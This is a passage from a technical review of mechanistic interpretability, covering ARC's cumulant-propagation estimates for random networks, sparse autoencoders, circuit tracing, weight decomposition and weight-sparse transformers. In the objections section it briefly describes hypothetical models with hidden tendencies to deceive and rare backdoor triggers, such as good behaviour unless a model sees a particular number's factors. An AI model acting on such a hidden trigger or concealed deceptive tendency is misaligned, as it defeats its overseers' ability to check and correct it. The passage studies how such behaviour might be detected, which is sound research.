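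Mathematicians reason about prime numbers in a similar way. About one in ln N of the numbers near N is prime. If whether n is prime were independent of whether n + 2 is, there would be about 6,200 pairs of primes below one million that differ by 2. However, if n is odd, so is n + 2, and divisibility by 3, 5 and all larger primes creates similar connections. Accounting for these raises the estimate to about 8,250, and the actual count is 8,169. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that Erdős and Ulam argued for Fermat's last theorem in this way in 1971, but that few people have tried to formalize the rules for such arguments.

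Formalizing them is hard because a true observation can make an estimate worse. Considering only that n and n + 2 are both odd or both even would double the estimate to about 12,500. Christiano and colleagues' main open problem is to find a general method that accepts sound arguments of this kind without accepting spurious ones.

### From one neuron to two layers

Suppose x and y are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and a neuron computes ReLU(3x + 4y). The sum inside the ReLU is also normally distributed, with mean 0, variance 3² + 4² = 25 and standard deviation 5. The neuron's average output is therefore the standard deviation divided by √(2π), or 5 / 2.51 = 1.99. This formula is exact and takes only a few operations, while the average of 100 random runs would typically be off by 0.29.

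The second layer is harder because the outputs of ReLU neurons aren't normally distributed and may be related. For example, h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x) each have a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. Suppose the next neuron computes ReLU(h₁ − h₂). If h₁ and h₂ were unrelated, their difference would have a variance of 0.68, and treating it as normally distributed would give an average output of 0.33.

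But h₁ and h₂ are never both nonzero, so their covariance is −0.16. This raises the variance of h₁ − h₂ to 0.34 + 0.34 + 2 × 0.16 = 1 and the estimate to 0.40, which is correct because h₁ − h₂ = x.

Covariance is not always enough. If the next neuron instead computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 2), it is on only when x is above 2 or below −2:

| What the estimate uses | Estimated average output |
|---|---|
| Means and variances | 0.027 |
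| Covariance as well | 0.005 |
| Third-order statistics as well | 0.016 |
| Exact answer | 0.017 |

The sum h₁ + h₂ has a long upper tail, which a normal distribution lacks, and the neuron is on only in that tail. The third-order statistics measure this lopsidedness. The table also shows that adding a statistic can make an estimate slightly worse before the next one makes it much better.

### Passing cumulants from layer to layer

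These statistics are called cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. A third-order cumulant is the average product of three quantities' deviations from their means. Higher-order cumulants measure what the lower orders leave out. For a normal distribution, every cumulant above the second order is zero, so ignoring the higher orders amounts to assuming the values are normally distributed.

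Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, use a method called cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues had introduced in 2022. It starts with the inputs, which are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1, so all their other cumulants are zero. The method then alternates between two steps:

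1. For a matrix of weights, it combines the cumulants exactly, just as 3² + 4² gave the variance of 3x + 4y.
2. For a layer of ReLUs, it replaces each ReLU with a polynomial that fits well over the values the neuron usually receives. A formula then gives the cumulants after the ReLU from those before it, and the method keeps only the largest terms.

At the last layer, the first-order cumulants are the estimated average outputs.

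The researchers choose a maximum order, K. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 means, 65,536 entries in its table of variances and covariances, and 16.8 million entries at the third order, so a higher K takes much more computation.

Dropping the higher-order terms works because the neurons in a wide random network are only weakly correlated. In a layer of n neurons, the covariance between two of them is typically about 1/√n, or 1/16 for a width of 256. Each successive term in the formula contains a higher power of the covariance, so the terms shrink quickly, from 1/16 to 1/256 to 1/4,096.

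A neuron's variance doesn't shrink this way, and neither do other cumulants that include the same neuron more than once. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate these separately and more accurately. In tests with four hidden layers, this made the average squared error fall in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the networks got wider. Without the separate calculation, extra width didn't reduce the error. The Alignment Research Center says its researchers discovered such details only after they made beating sampling their goal.

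### Faster than sampling by a factor of the width

If the number of layers is fixed, running a network of width n takes about n² operations. The average of N random runs has a squared error of about 1/N. To get a squared error just below 1/n², sampling needs slightly more than n² runs, or about n⁴ operations.

Cumulants up to second order are not quite accurate enough for this, so the method also needs third-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues found a compact way to store these that reduces the work to about n³ operations, n times fewer than sampling. They proved that their method can be at least n times faster than sampling, up to a constant factor, whenever the squared error has to be about 1/n² or smaller.

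The theorem covers wide networks with any fixed number of layers, but it assumes polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU. It also concerns the average error over random weights, so the estimate for a particular network could still be far off.

Wu and colleagues tested their method on ReLU networks by comparing its estimates with the average of about 17 billion random runs. At width 256 and with the same number of operations, the best versions of the method had a squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and about 10 to 100 times lower for networks with four. In some tests with four hidden layers, the method matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than 1/100 of the operations. Spreading the sample inputs evenly, a standard way to improve sampling, helped by a factor of at most about 10.

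Random networks need no explanation beyond their weights. The method uses only the distribution the weights were drawn from, and it performs as well as it does because the networks have no other structure.

### Rare outputs

Deduction has a larger advantage for rare events, because small probabilities can be multiplied. ARC gives the example of a failure that requires three unrelated conditions, each with a one-in-a-million probability. The failure has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so observing it would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows that the conditions are unrelated can estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million runs in total.

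Wu and colleagues tested the method on rare outputs by replacing the last layer of ReLUs with a rule that outputs 1 if a value is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that a value exceeds 3. They compared the method, using cumulants up to the third order, with 5,695 random runs, which take about the same number of operations.

Estimating a probability p by sampling N runs gives a typical error of about 1/√(pN) as a fraction of p. When p is below 1/N, this error is more than 100%, so guessing zero would be better. When p is 100 times lower than 1/N, or about 1 in 570,000, the typical error of sampling is 1,000%. Wu and colleagues' estimates had an error below 30% at that probability, and sampling would need about six million runs to match them. Their estimates were more accurate than every alternative they tried until p was nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/N.

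ARC hopes to train networks using such estimates. Ordinary training can't teach a network to avoid a disaster that never occurs in the training data, but an estimate could include the disaster's probability. In a first test, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16, using only estimates of the error. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates become less reliable once the weights are no longer random.

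### Depth and running time

The method gets worse as networks get deeper. For L hidden layers of width n, Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ. With K = 4, doubling the depth would multiply this limit by 16. In the tests with eight layers, the method did worse than sampling when K reached 4. It is also unknown whether any mechanistic estimate can match sampling when the depth grows without limit, or when the width is fixed and the error must be made ever smaller.

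Cumulant propagation is also often slower than sampling in practice, even when it uses fewer operations. Sampling consists almost entirely of large matrix multiplications, which computers do very efficiently. Cumulant propagation also needs many small calculations, which account for a small share of the operations but most of the time. Wu and colleagues expect better software to solve this.

To find better methods for deep networks, the center organized a contest with AIcrowd, which hosts such competitions. Contestants write programs that estimate a random network's average outputs from its weights, and may also use sampling, within a limited number of operations. In the first phase, the networks had 32 layers of width 256, and the limit allowed roughly 65,000 runs of the network.

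According to jamesrahenry, who took part in the contest, methods based on sampling did best among those that contestants made public. Many of them also used the weights, for example to find neurons that are nearly always on and spend less computation on them. One team calculated that even a perfect version of the standard formulas would have come only about fifth. In jamesrahenry's own tests, formulas beat sampling in networks of up to about 24 layers at width 64, and were still ahead past 48 layers at width 1,024. The contest's networks were almost exactly at the point where the two approaches perform equally well.

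The second phase, described in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, closed on October 17, 2026. It used networks with 16 layers of width 1,024. Their ratio L/n is 1/64, the same as in Wu and colleagues' successful four-layer tests, so formulas should do much better in this phase.

### Structure that low-order statistics miss

Training can create relationships that involve many neurons at once. Suppose ten neurons each output 1 or −1, and their product is always 1. Any nine of them can be independent, so every statistic that involves nine or fewer neurons is the same as for ten independent neurons. If the network outputs "yes" whenever the product is 1, it always outputs "yes", but a low-order estimate is that it does so half the time.

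An estimator can't feasibly track every possible relationship, because there are about 280 quadrillion ways to choose ten neurons from a layer of 256. But it could easily handle a single tenth-order cumulant if someone pointed out which one matters. ARC calls this kind of help "advice", and it plays the same role as the explanation in the matching sampling principle.

### Advice as a compressed description of the weights

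One proposal is for the advice to describe a more structured distribution from which the network's actual weights would be a typical draw. For example, half of the 256 neurons in a layer might be exact copies of the other half. This would be extremely unlikely if the weights were independent random numbers, but it is typical of a distribution that draws 128 neurons at random and copies each one. Given this advice, an estimator can treat the 128 originals as random and account for the copying exactly.

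The second description is also about half as long as the list of weights. ARC hopes that any structure that would mislead an estimator also allows a shorter description of the weights. The researchers would then need only an estimator that works for every set of weights that can't be compressed, and a compressed description of each trained network. The estimator would work on the description instead of the original weights.

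It must also be quick to recover the weights from the description. The training program, the data and the random seed together specify every weight in a network, and they can be far shorter than the list of weights. But recovering the weights from them means repeating the training, and we learn almost nothing from them about how the network works. In ARC's example, a short program and a seed can specify AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. The advice might therefore need to be a series of programs, each longer than the one before but faster to run.

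The Alignment Research Center (ARC) doubts that this proposal works quite as stated. Its counterexample uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. A network could apply such a function to its own weights and use the result as the weights of a second network. If the second network had a simple structure, the useful advice would be a short description of the function's output, which might not lead to a short description of the original weights. ARC also doesn't know whether an algorithm could find the compressed description as quickly as training finds the weights.

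### The no-coincidence principle

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects suitable advice to exist because it believes what the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle: if something would be extremely unlikely by chance, there is a reason for it. ARC describes how Gowers used this principle to help explain why mathematicians sometimes think an unproved statement is probably true.

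ARC illustrates this with random reversible circuits, which map each pattern of N bits to a pattern of N bits so that no two patterns give the same output. There are (2ᴺ)! such mappings, so a random circuit has only about a 1 in (2ᴺ)! chance of leaving every pattern unchanged. For three bits, that is 1 in 40,320, and for ten bits it is about 1 in 10²⁶⁴⁰. Anyone who found such a circuit for ten bits would look for an explanation, such as the second half of the circuit undoing the first.

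Similarly, if a trained network's average output is very far from the estimate for random weights, the principle implies that some structure in the weights is responsible. ARC accepts that simple estimates often fail, but makes the unproven claim that a better argument would explain each failure.

### Recording structure during training

The Alignment Research Center likens its plan for building up explanations during training to a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, for which cumulant propagation works without advice. If an algorithm could update the advice after each training step, there would also be good advice at the end of training.

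Sometimes a network's history contains information that isn't visible in its weights. Suppose someone draws a million random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. This network may have no special structure, so an estimate that treats its weights as ordinary random numbers will probably be too low. Someone who knew the network was chosen this way could correct the estimate.

The estimator would have to use such advice without verifying it, since it has no quick way to do so. ARC considers this acceptable because a method that works would be accurate on average over the randomness of training, even if nobody can verify the advice. This is still a major difference from the verifiers for the largest-number and permutation networks, where a false explanation could never raise the proved accuracy above the true accuracy.

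### Trained networks so far

Results for trained networks are only partial. Wu and colleagues mention earlier work by Fischer and others, who used means and covariances, but no higher-order cumulants, to train small networks, including ones that recognize handwritten digits.

In small trained language models, estimating the probability of rare outputs from the models' internal values worked better than plain sampling but worse than searching for inputs that produce those outputs. The team then turned to random networks, as *Low probability estimation* describes.

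ARC has also studied networks with one very wide hidden layer, where the first layer of weights is random and only the second is trained. Here the advice is the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network. The researchers believe they can learn these coefficients during training. They then have to sum an infinite series to get the average output. In late 2025, they could do this by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but were still looking for a faster method for more moderate widths.

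By mid-November 2026, the Alignment Research Center had not posted a method that beats sampling on fully trained networks.

### Objections and replies

The center's website also links to a series of posts by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, about obstacles to its plans. One is that some of a network's behavior can't be explained by looking only inside the network. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and its weights merely record the pattern. An explanation has to take some facts like this as given. But if it also takes "the model behaves well when asked to" as given, it is useless for safety.

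ARC responds by treating the data and the network differently. Researchers can learn facts about the data from samples, because nobody has optimized the world to fool them. But training has optimized the network's weights to look good, so researchers need to understand the network mechanistically.

Samples can give more accurate estimates when used this way. Suppose researchers have 100 samples from a normal distribution with a known variance of 1 and an unknown mean, which is actually 0. They want to estimate how often a value exceeds 3, which is about once in 740 draws. Counting such values in the sample gives a typical error of about 270%. Estimating the mean from the sample and calculating the probability from it gives an error of about 33%.

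This reply is weaker when the data comes from other AI models. Other models now write much of a language model's input, and training has optimized those models too. Sampling still shows what such text looks like, but the argument that nobody has optimized the source no longer applies.

A second objection is that an explanation of limited length can't cover everything, and nobody knows how to make it cover what matters. For example, a model may encode the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting them. An algorithm that rewards deep explanations might then work on deriving the law of gravity, which the model doesn't use, and never get to a hidden tendency to deceive. ARC now plans to have the explanation describe all the structure that training creates, instead of answering one chosen question. The estimator would handle the remaining, accidental details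 by using more computation. This plan avoids having to choose what to explain, but it requires a far more ambitious explanation.

Very rare triggers are another problem. A model could behave well unless it sees the factors of a particular huge number that nobody knows how to factor. This is so unlikely on ordinary inputs that even a tiny error in the estimate would hide it. ARC proposes searching for input distributions that make failures more likely and training the model on those. For this trigger, the search would have to include distributions that nobody can sample from, because sampling would require knowing the factors. A mechanistic estimate might still work for them, but current methods are far from being able to produce one.

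Paul Christiano, who returned to the center as executive director in 2026, divides its program into two bets in *Returning to ARC*. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was. Christiano gives this less than even odds, and sees about a 10% chance of achieving the most ambitious goals before AI makes the researchers' work obsolete. If the program fails, Christiano thinks there is a good chance this will become clear within six to twelve months.

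## Compressed explanations of language models

ARC wants algorithms to use its explanations, so the explanations can be as long as the network itself. Most researchers who study language models want explanations that people can read, which have to be far shorter. A simple way to test such an explanation is to replace part of the model with it and measure how much worse the predictions get.

Researchers have tried to shorten the description of several parts of a language model. Sparse autoencoders rewrite its activations, the numbers that its layers pass on. Circuit tracing replaces the MLP layers with components that are easier to interpret, and weight decomposition splits up the weights. All three methods usually make the model's predictions clearly worse.

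### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so a concept corresponds to a pattern across many neurons. Researchers call such a pattern a direction.

A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network for finding these directions. Researchers train it on the activations at one point in a model. Its encoder turns each list of activations into a much longer list of feature values, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each active feature's value by that feature's direction and adds the results to rebuild the activations. Training pushes the autoencoder to rebuild the activations accurately with few active features.

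For example, an autoencoder for two neurons might have three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). For the activations (3, 4), the encoder measures how strongly each direction is present and gets 3, 4 and 5. If only one feature may be active, the encoder keeps the largest value, 5, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The first two features could also rebuild these activations, but only together. Researchers then label the third feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

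In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) replaced the activations at one of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers with an autoencoder's reconstruction and measured the average loss in bits. A loss of 5 bits means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 1/2⁵, or 1/32.

| Layer with the reconstruction | Loss in bits | Same top choice as the original model |
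|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.29 | 100% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 67% |
| 24 | 7.90 | 47% |
| 16 | 10.72 | 18% |
| 4 | 15.72 | 0.8% |

Guessing uniformly among all tokens gives a loss of 16.97 bits, so the reconstruction at layer 4 removes nearly all of the model's ability to predict tokens. Reconstructions at early layers are less accurate, and the many layers after them amplify the errors. The researchers kept the 64 strongest features in every case, but some autoencoders normally use a different rule, so these figures may overstate their losses. In GPT-2 Small, the loss rose only from 7.19 to 7.39 bits.

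### Circuit tracing

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point but not how the model computes them. A transcoder instead imitates an MLP layer. It takes the layer's input and predicts the output using a few active features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can each contribute to the outputs of several MLP layers. Their method has six steps:

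1. Train the transcoder to predict the outputs of all the MLP layers.
2. Put it in place of those layers. The result, called the replacement model, keeps the original attention layers.
3. For one prompt, copy the attention patterns from the original model and add a correction at each layer so that the outputs match exactly.
4. Draw a graph with an arrow from each active feature to every later feature it affects. The size of the effect is the feature's activity times a weight, so an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.5 contribute 1.5.
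5. Remove the features and arrows that have little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by 20%.
6. Change some features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

In one example, a model completes the acronym of the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", given its first letter, N. The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for outputting D, A and G, which lead to the answer "DAG".

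The corrections in step 3 guarantee the right output on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the transcoder is accurate. Without them, the best replacement model for an 18-layer language model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The researchers had left out tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with at least 80% confidence, which made the test fairly demanding. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still gives a figure of about 50%. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a model with 0.6 billion weights, but on a narrow set of prompts written for that study.

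Even a corrected replacement may work differently from the original. When Ameisen and colleagues changed a feature in both, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew quickly over later layers. The graphs also don't explain attention. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but it left out how the model identified 1945 as correct.

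Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, question whether transcoders are necessary. They kept only a layer's most active neurons and trained one matrix to correct the layer's output. In Gemma 3 4B, this changed the predictions less than transcoders did. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons did worse, but they had not used such a correction. Transcoders still have an advantage for very specific concepts. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature responded to the right phrase 76% of the time, while single neurons almost never did.

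### Decomposing the weights

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) tried to explain the weights directly. They studied a four-layer language model with 67 million weights and wrote each of its 24 main matrices as a sum of rank-one pieces, plus a small remainder. Gross and colleagues also used rank-one pieces, to approximate attention tables.

A second network learns to predict which pieces the model needs for each token. Training then partly or completely removes the other pieces, in many combinations, and penalizes any change in the output. Some combinations are random, and a search picks others that change the output as much as possible. Another penalty keeps the number of needed pieces low.

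Testing many combinations of removals rules out explanations that are only lookup tables. For each training text, someone could invent a piece that reproduces the model's output on that text and mark all the other pieces as unnecessary. Removing all the others at once would give the right output, even though the pieces would not explain how the model works. Removing only some of them would spoil the output, because the ones left in would interfere.

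The finished decomposition uses about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 are necessary for any one token. Keeping only the necessary pieces raises the model's perplexity from 15 to between 19 and 20. The original model reached that perplexity after 8% to 12% of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a corresponding figure of 10% for GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder at a single layer, though the two models are too different to compare closely.

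The description is much shorter for one token than for the whole model. Each piece takes 1,536 or 3,840 numbers to describe, depending on the matrix. The 205 pieces for one token therefore take at most 790,000 numbers, less than 3% of the 28 million weights in these matrices. All 10,000 pieces take between 15 and 38 million numbers, so the complete description is roughly as long as the weights.

It is also unreliable in the worst case. In a search for a harmful combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces, the difference from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160, where 0 means identical. A proof that assumed the worst about these pieces, as Gross and colleagues' proofs do for unexplained parts, would be vacuous. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is unnecessary because such combinations hardly matter in practice. But they don't know how much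 robustness is needed for explanations of single texts to combine into an explanation of the whole model.

They also tested whether transcoders imitate MLP layers. Transcoders trained together in all four layers raised the loss by as little as 0.32. When each received the original model's activations, which should have made its task easier, the increase was 1.6 to 2.2. The transcoders had apparently learned to compensate for one another's errors. The weight decomposition raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in both tests. Some transcoders raised it by less than that when used together, as in training, so a low loss can partly reflect such compensation.

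### Do retrained explanations agree?

All three kinds of explanation come from training, so they can depend on the random seed, just as a model's behaviour does. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data with different seeds. The order of the features is arbitrary, so they matched each feature in one autoencoder to a feature in the other. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions) with those of its match.

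Two autoencoders trained on Llama-3-8B from different random seeds, with 131,000 features each, shared only 30% of their features. Autoencoders a quarter of that size, trained on a Pythia model with 160 million weights, shared 42%. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others. Some of these features had clear meanings, so a single autoencoder will miss meaningful features that another would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

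Later results depend heavily on the autoencoder's size and on how researchers measure agreement. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that 93.3% of features matched between seeds, but its autoencoder had only 15 features. *Position* (2025) argues that researchers should prioritize consistency. It reports an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features with suitable design choices, but an average can be that high even if many features have no close match.

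For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on GPT-2 activations. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders, but most features reappeared in nearly all of them or almost none. The researchers compared only decoder directions, so features matched more easily than under Paulo and Belrose's rule. Removing unstable features had little effect on the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones. Many unstable features responded to details such as capital letters or fragments of words.

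The unstable features also covered much the same part of the activation space in every autoencoder. Two autoencoders can preserve the same information with different features, just as a map position can be given as distances north and east or as distances northeast and northwest. A researcher who only needs the information can use either autoencoder, but one who claims to have found the concepts the model uses needs a reason to prefer one of them.

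Accurate predictions don't show which features are right. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared an autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens with others trained on less data. For Gemma-2-2B, an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its features closely matched features of the larger-data autoencoder. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

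Transcoders also learn many features that don't reappear when they are trained again with a different random seed. When Shabalin and Piotrowski increased a transcoder's size from 32,000 features to a million, the number that reappeared with a second seed rose only from 9,800 to 22,000. About half of those 22,000 closely matched individual neurons in the original model. Those neurons are the same whatever the transcoder's seed, so both training runs could converge on them.

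Weight decompositions agree less across seeds than standard transcoders do. The directions in Bushnaq and colleagues' pieces had an average similarity of about 0.5 to their closest match under another seed, compared with 0.13 before training. They suspect that many decompositions are equally faithful to the same weights. If so, the problem is similar to that of the two circuits in the XOR network, and better training alone won't produce a single decomposition.

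### Models trained to be easier to explain

Srinivas argues in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals* that looking for structure in ordinary models is the wrong approach. Training rewards only a model's outputs, so many different internal arrangements are equally good, and there is no reason to expect training to produce a readable one. Srinivas would make readability a requirement of training.

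In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers while forcing most weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections.

They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed everything else at its average value. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

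The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. These components have 41 connections in total, so even this explanation covers only part of what they do.

In a task about nested lists, the model decides whether it needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text so far. From this explanation, the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. It did, both in the full sparse model and in ordinary models of similar ability. This successful prediction is stronger evidence for the explanation than the circuit's accuracy on the original task, because the researchers had not used the long lists to find the circuit.

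The main drawback of sparse models is that they take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues have struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

Researchers have begun to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They train a sparse model alongside an existing model and add layers that translate between the two models' activations. In one test, they changed the sparse model's representation of the opening quotation mark from double to single, then translated that change into the ordinary model's activations. The ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark.

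A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial share of the individual nonzero weights in sparse models have a role that can be explained on its own, which is not true of ordinary models.

### A certificate for sparse autoencoders

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also developed a way to certify that a sparse autoencoder preserves something useful about a model. They use the reconstruction to derive an upper bound on the original model's average loss, and consider the bound non-vacuous if it is below the loss from uniform guessing.

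For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B and a sample of 5,008 texts, the limit is the sum of four amounts:

| Part of the limit | Bits |
|---|---|
| Average loss with the reconstruction | 6.21 |
| Average difference between this loss and the original model's | 0.92 |
| Allowance for texts that need features not seen in an earlier sample | 0.05 |
| Allowance for sampling error | 1.06 |
| Total | 8.24 |

The total is well below 16.97, the loss from guessing, but far above the model's measured loss of 5.30. More text would shrink only the last amount, so the limit would stay above 7.1 bits. The limit counts the damage from the reconstruction twice, because the first amount already includes most of the second.

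Sampling the original model directly gives a much tighter limit of 5.59 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge this and explain that their certificate is meant to test the autoencoder. A stricter version, which must allow for every possible set of features of the same size, gives 16.46 bits, barely better than guessing. For the reconstructions they tested at layers 4 to 16, no amount of text would bring the limit below the level of guessing.

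These statistical guarantees hold with 95% confidence, and only for text from the same source as the sample, in this case English web pages. A proof about all inputs does not depend on a sample or have this chance of being wrong.

The certificate also covers only the average loss. Suppose a fault gives the model the worst possible score, about 18 bits, on one text in a million. This raises the average by only about 0.00001 bits, so the certificate can remain correct even though the model fails on every such text. In Gross and colleagues' proofs, such an input would never count as correct.

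### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve practical goals such as controlling it. Supporters of "ambitious" interpretability want explanations complete enough to make such predictions, while supporters of "pragmatic" interpretability accept partial explanations if they help with a particular task.

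Partial explanations can be useful. Bushnaq and colleagues changed how their model predicts emoticons by editing one of its 10,000 pieces, without needing to understand the others. But the unexplained part of a model may contain the behaviour that matters most. A researcher who understands how a model usually refuses harmful requests may still miss a rare trigger that makes it comply.

The main argument against the ambitious approach is that large models contain too much information for anyone to follow. The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each. That is about as much as 27,000 books of 600,000 characters each, which would take 73 years to read at one a day. If most of this information affects the model's behaviour, any readable explanation has to leave out nearly all of it. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott criticised the field in their 2025 essay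 *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability*.

The size of the weights doesn't rule out a short explanation. Some of the information in them is redundant, and much of the rest may consist of separate facts. An explanation could describe how a model stores and retrieves facts without listing them all. But researchers haven't shown that the remaining information is simple. Gao and colleagues, who are working towards complete explanations, accept that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

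One suggested compromise is to explain a large model only on a narrow but important range of inputs, such as those where it might deceive someone. This would take less computation than explaining everything, but researchers would have to know in advance which inputs matter.

Another reply is that people may not need to read the explanation. ARC plans to give its explanations to an algorithm, and Gao and colleagues expect that large circuits may need automated analysis. Computers already check proofs. Few people will ever read the whole computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but a program can check every step.

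This removes the limit on length, but the explanation must still be accurate. A computer can't recover information that an explanation has left out, so a replacement model that chooses the wrong token half the time is a poor basis for a guarantee. People also need a reason to trust the computer's conclusion. A sound verifier provides one, but ARC's estimates have no such safeguard.
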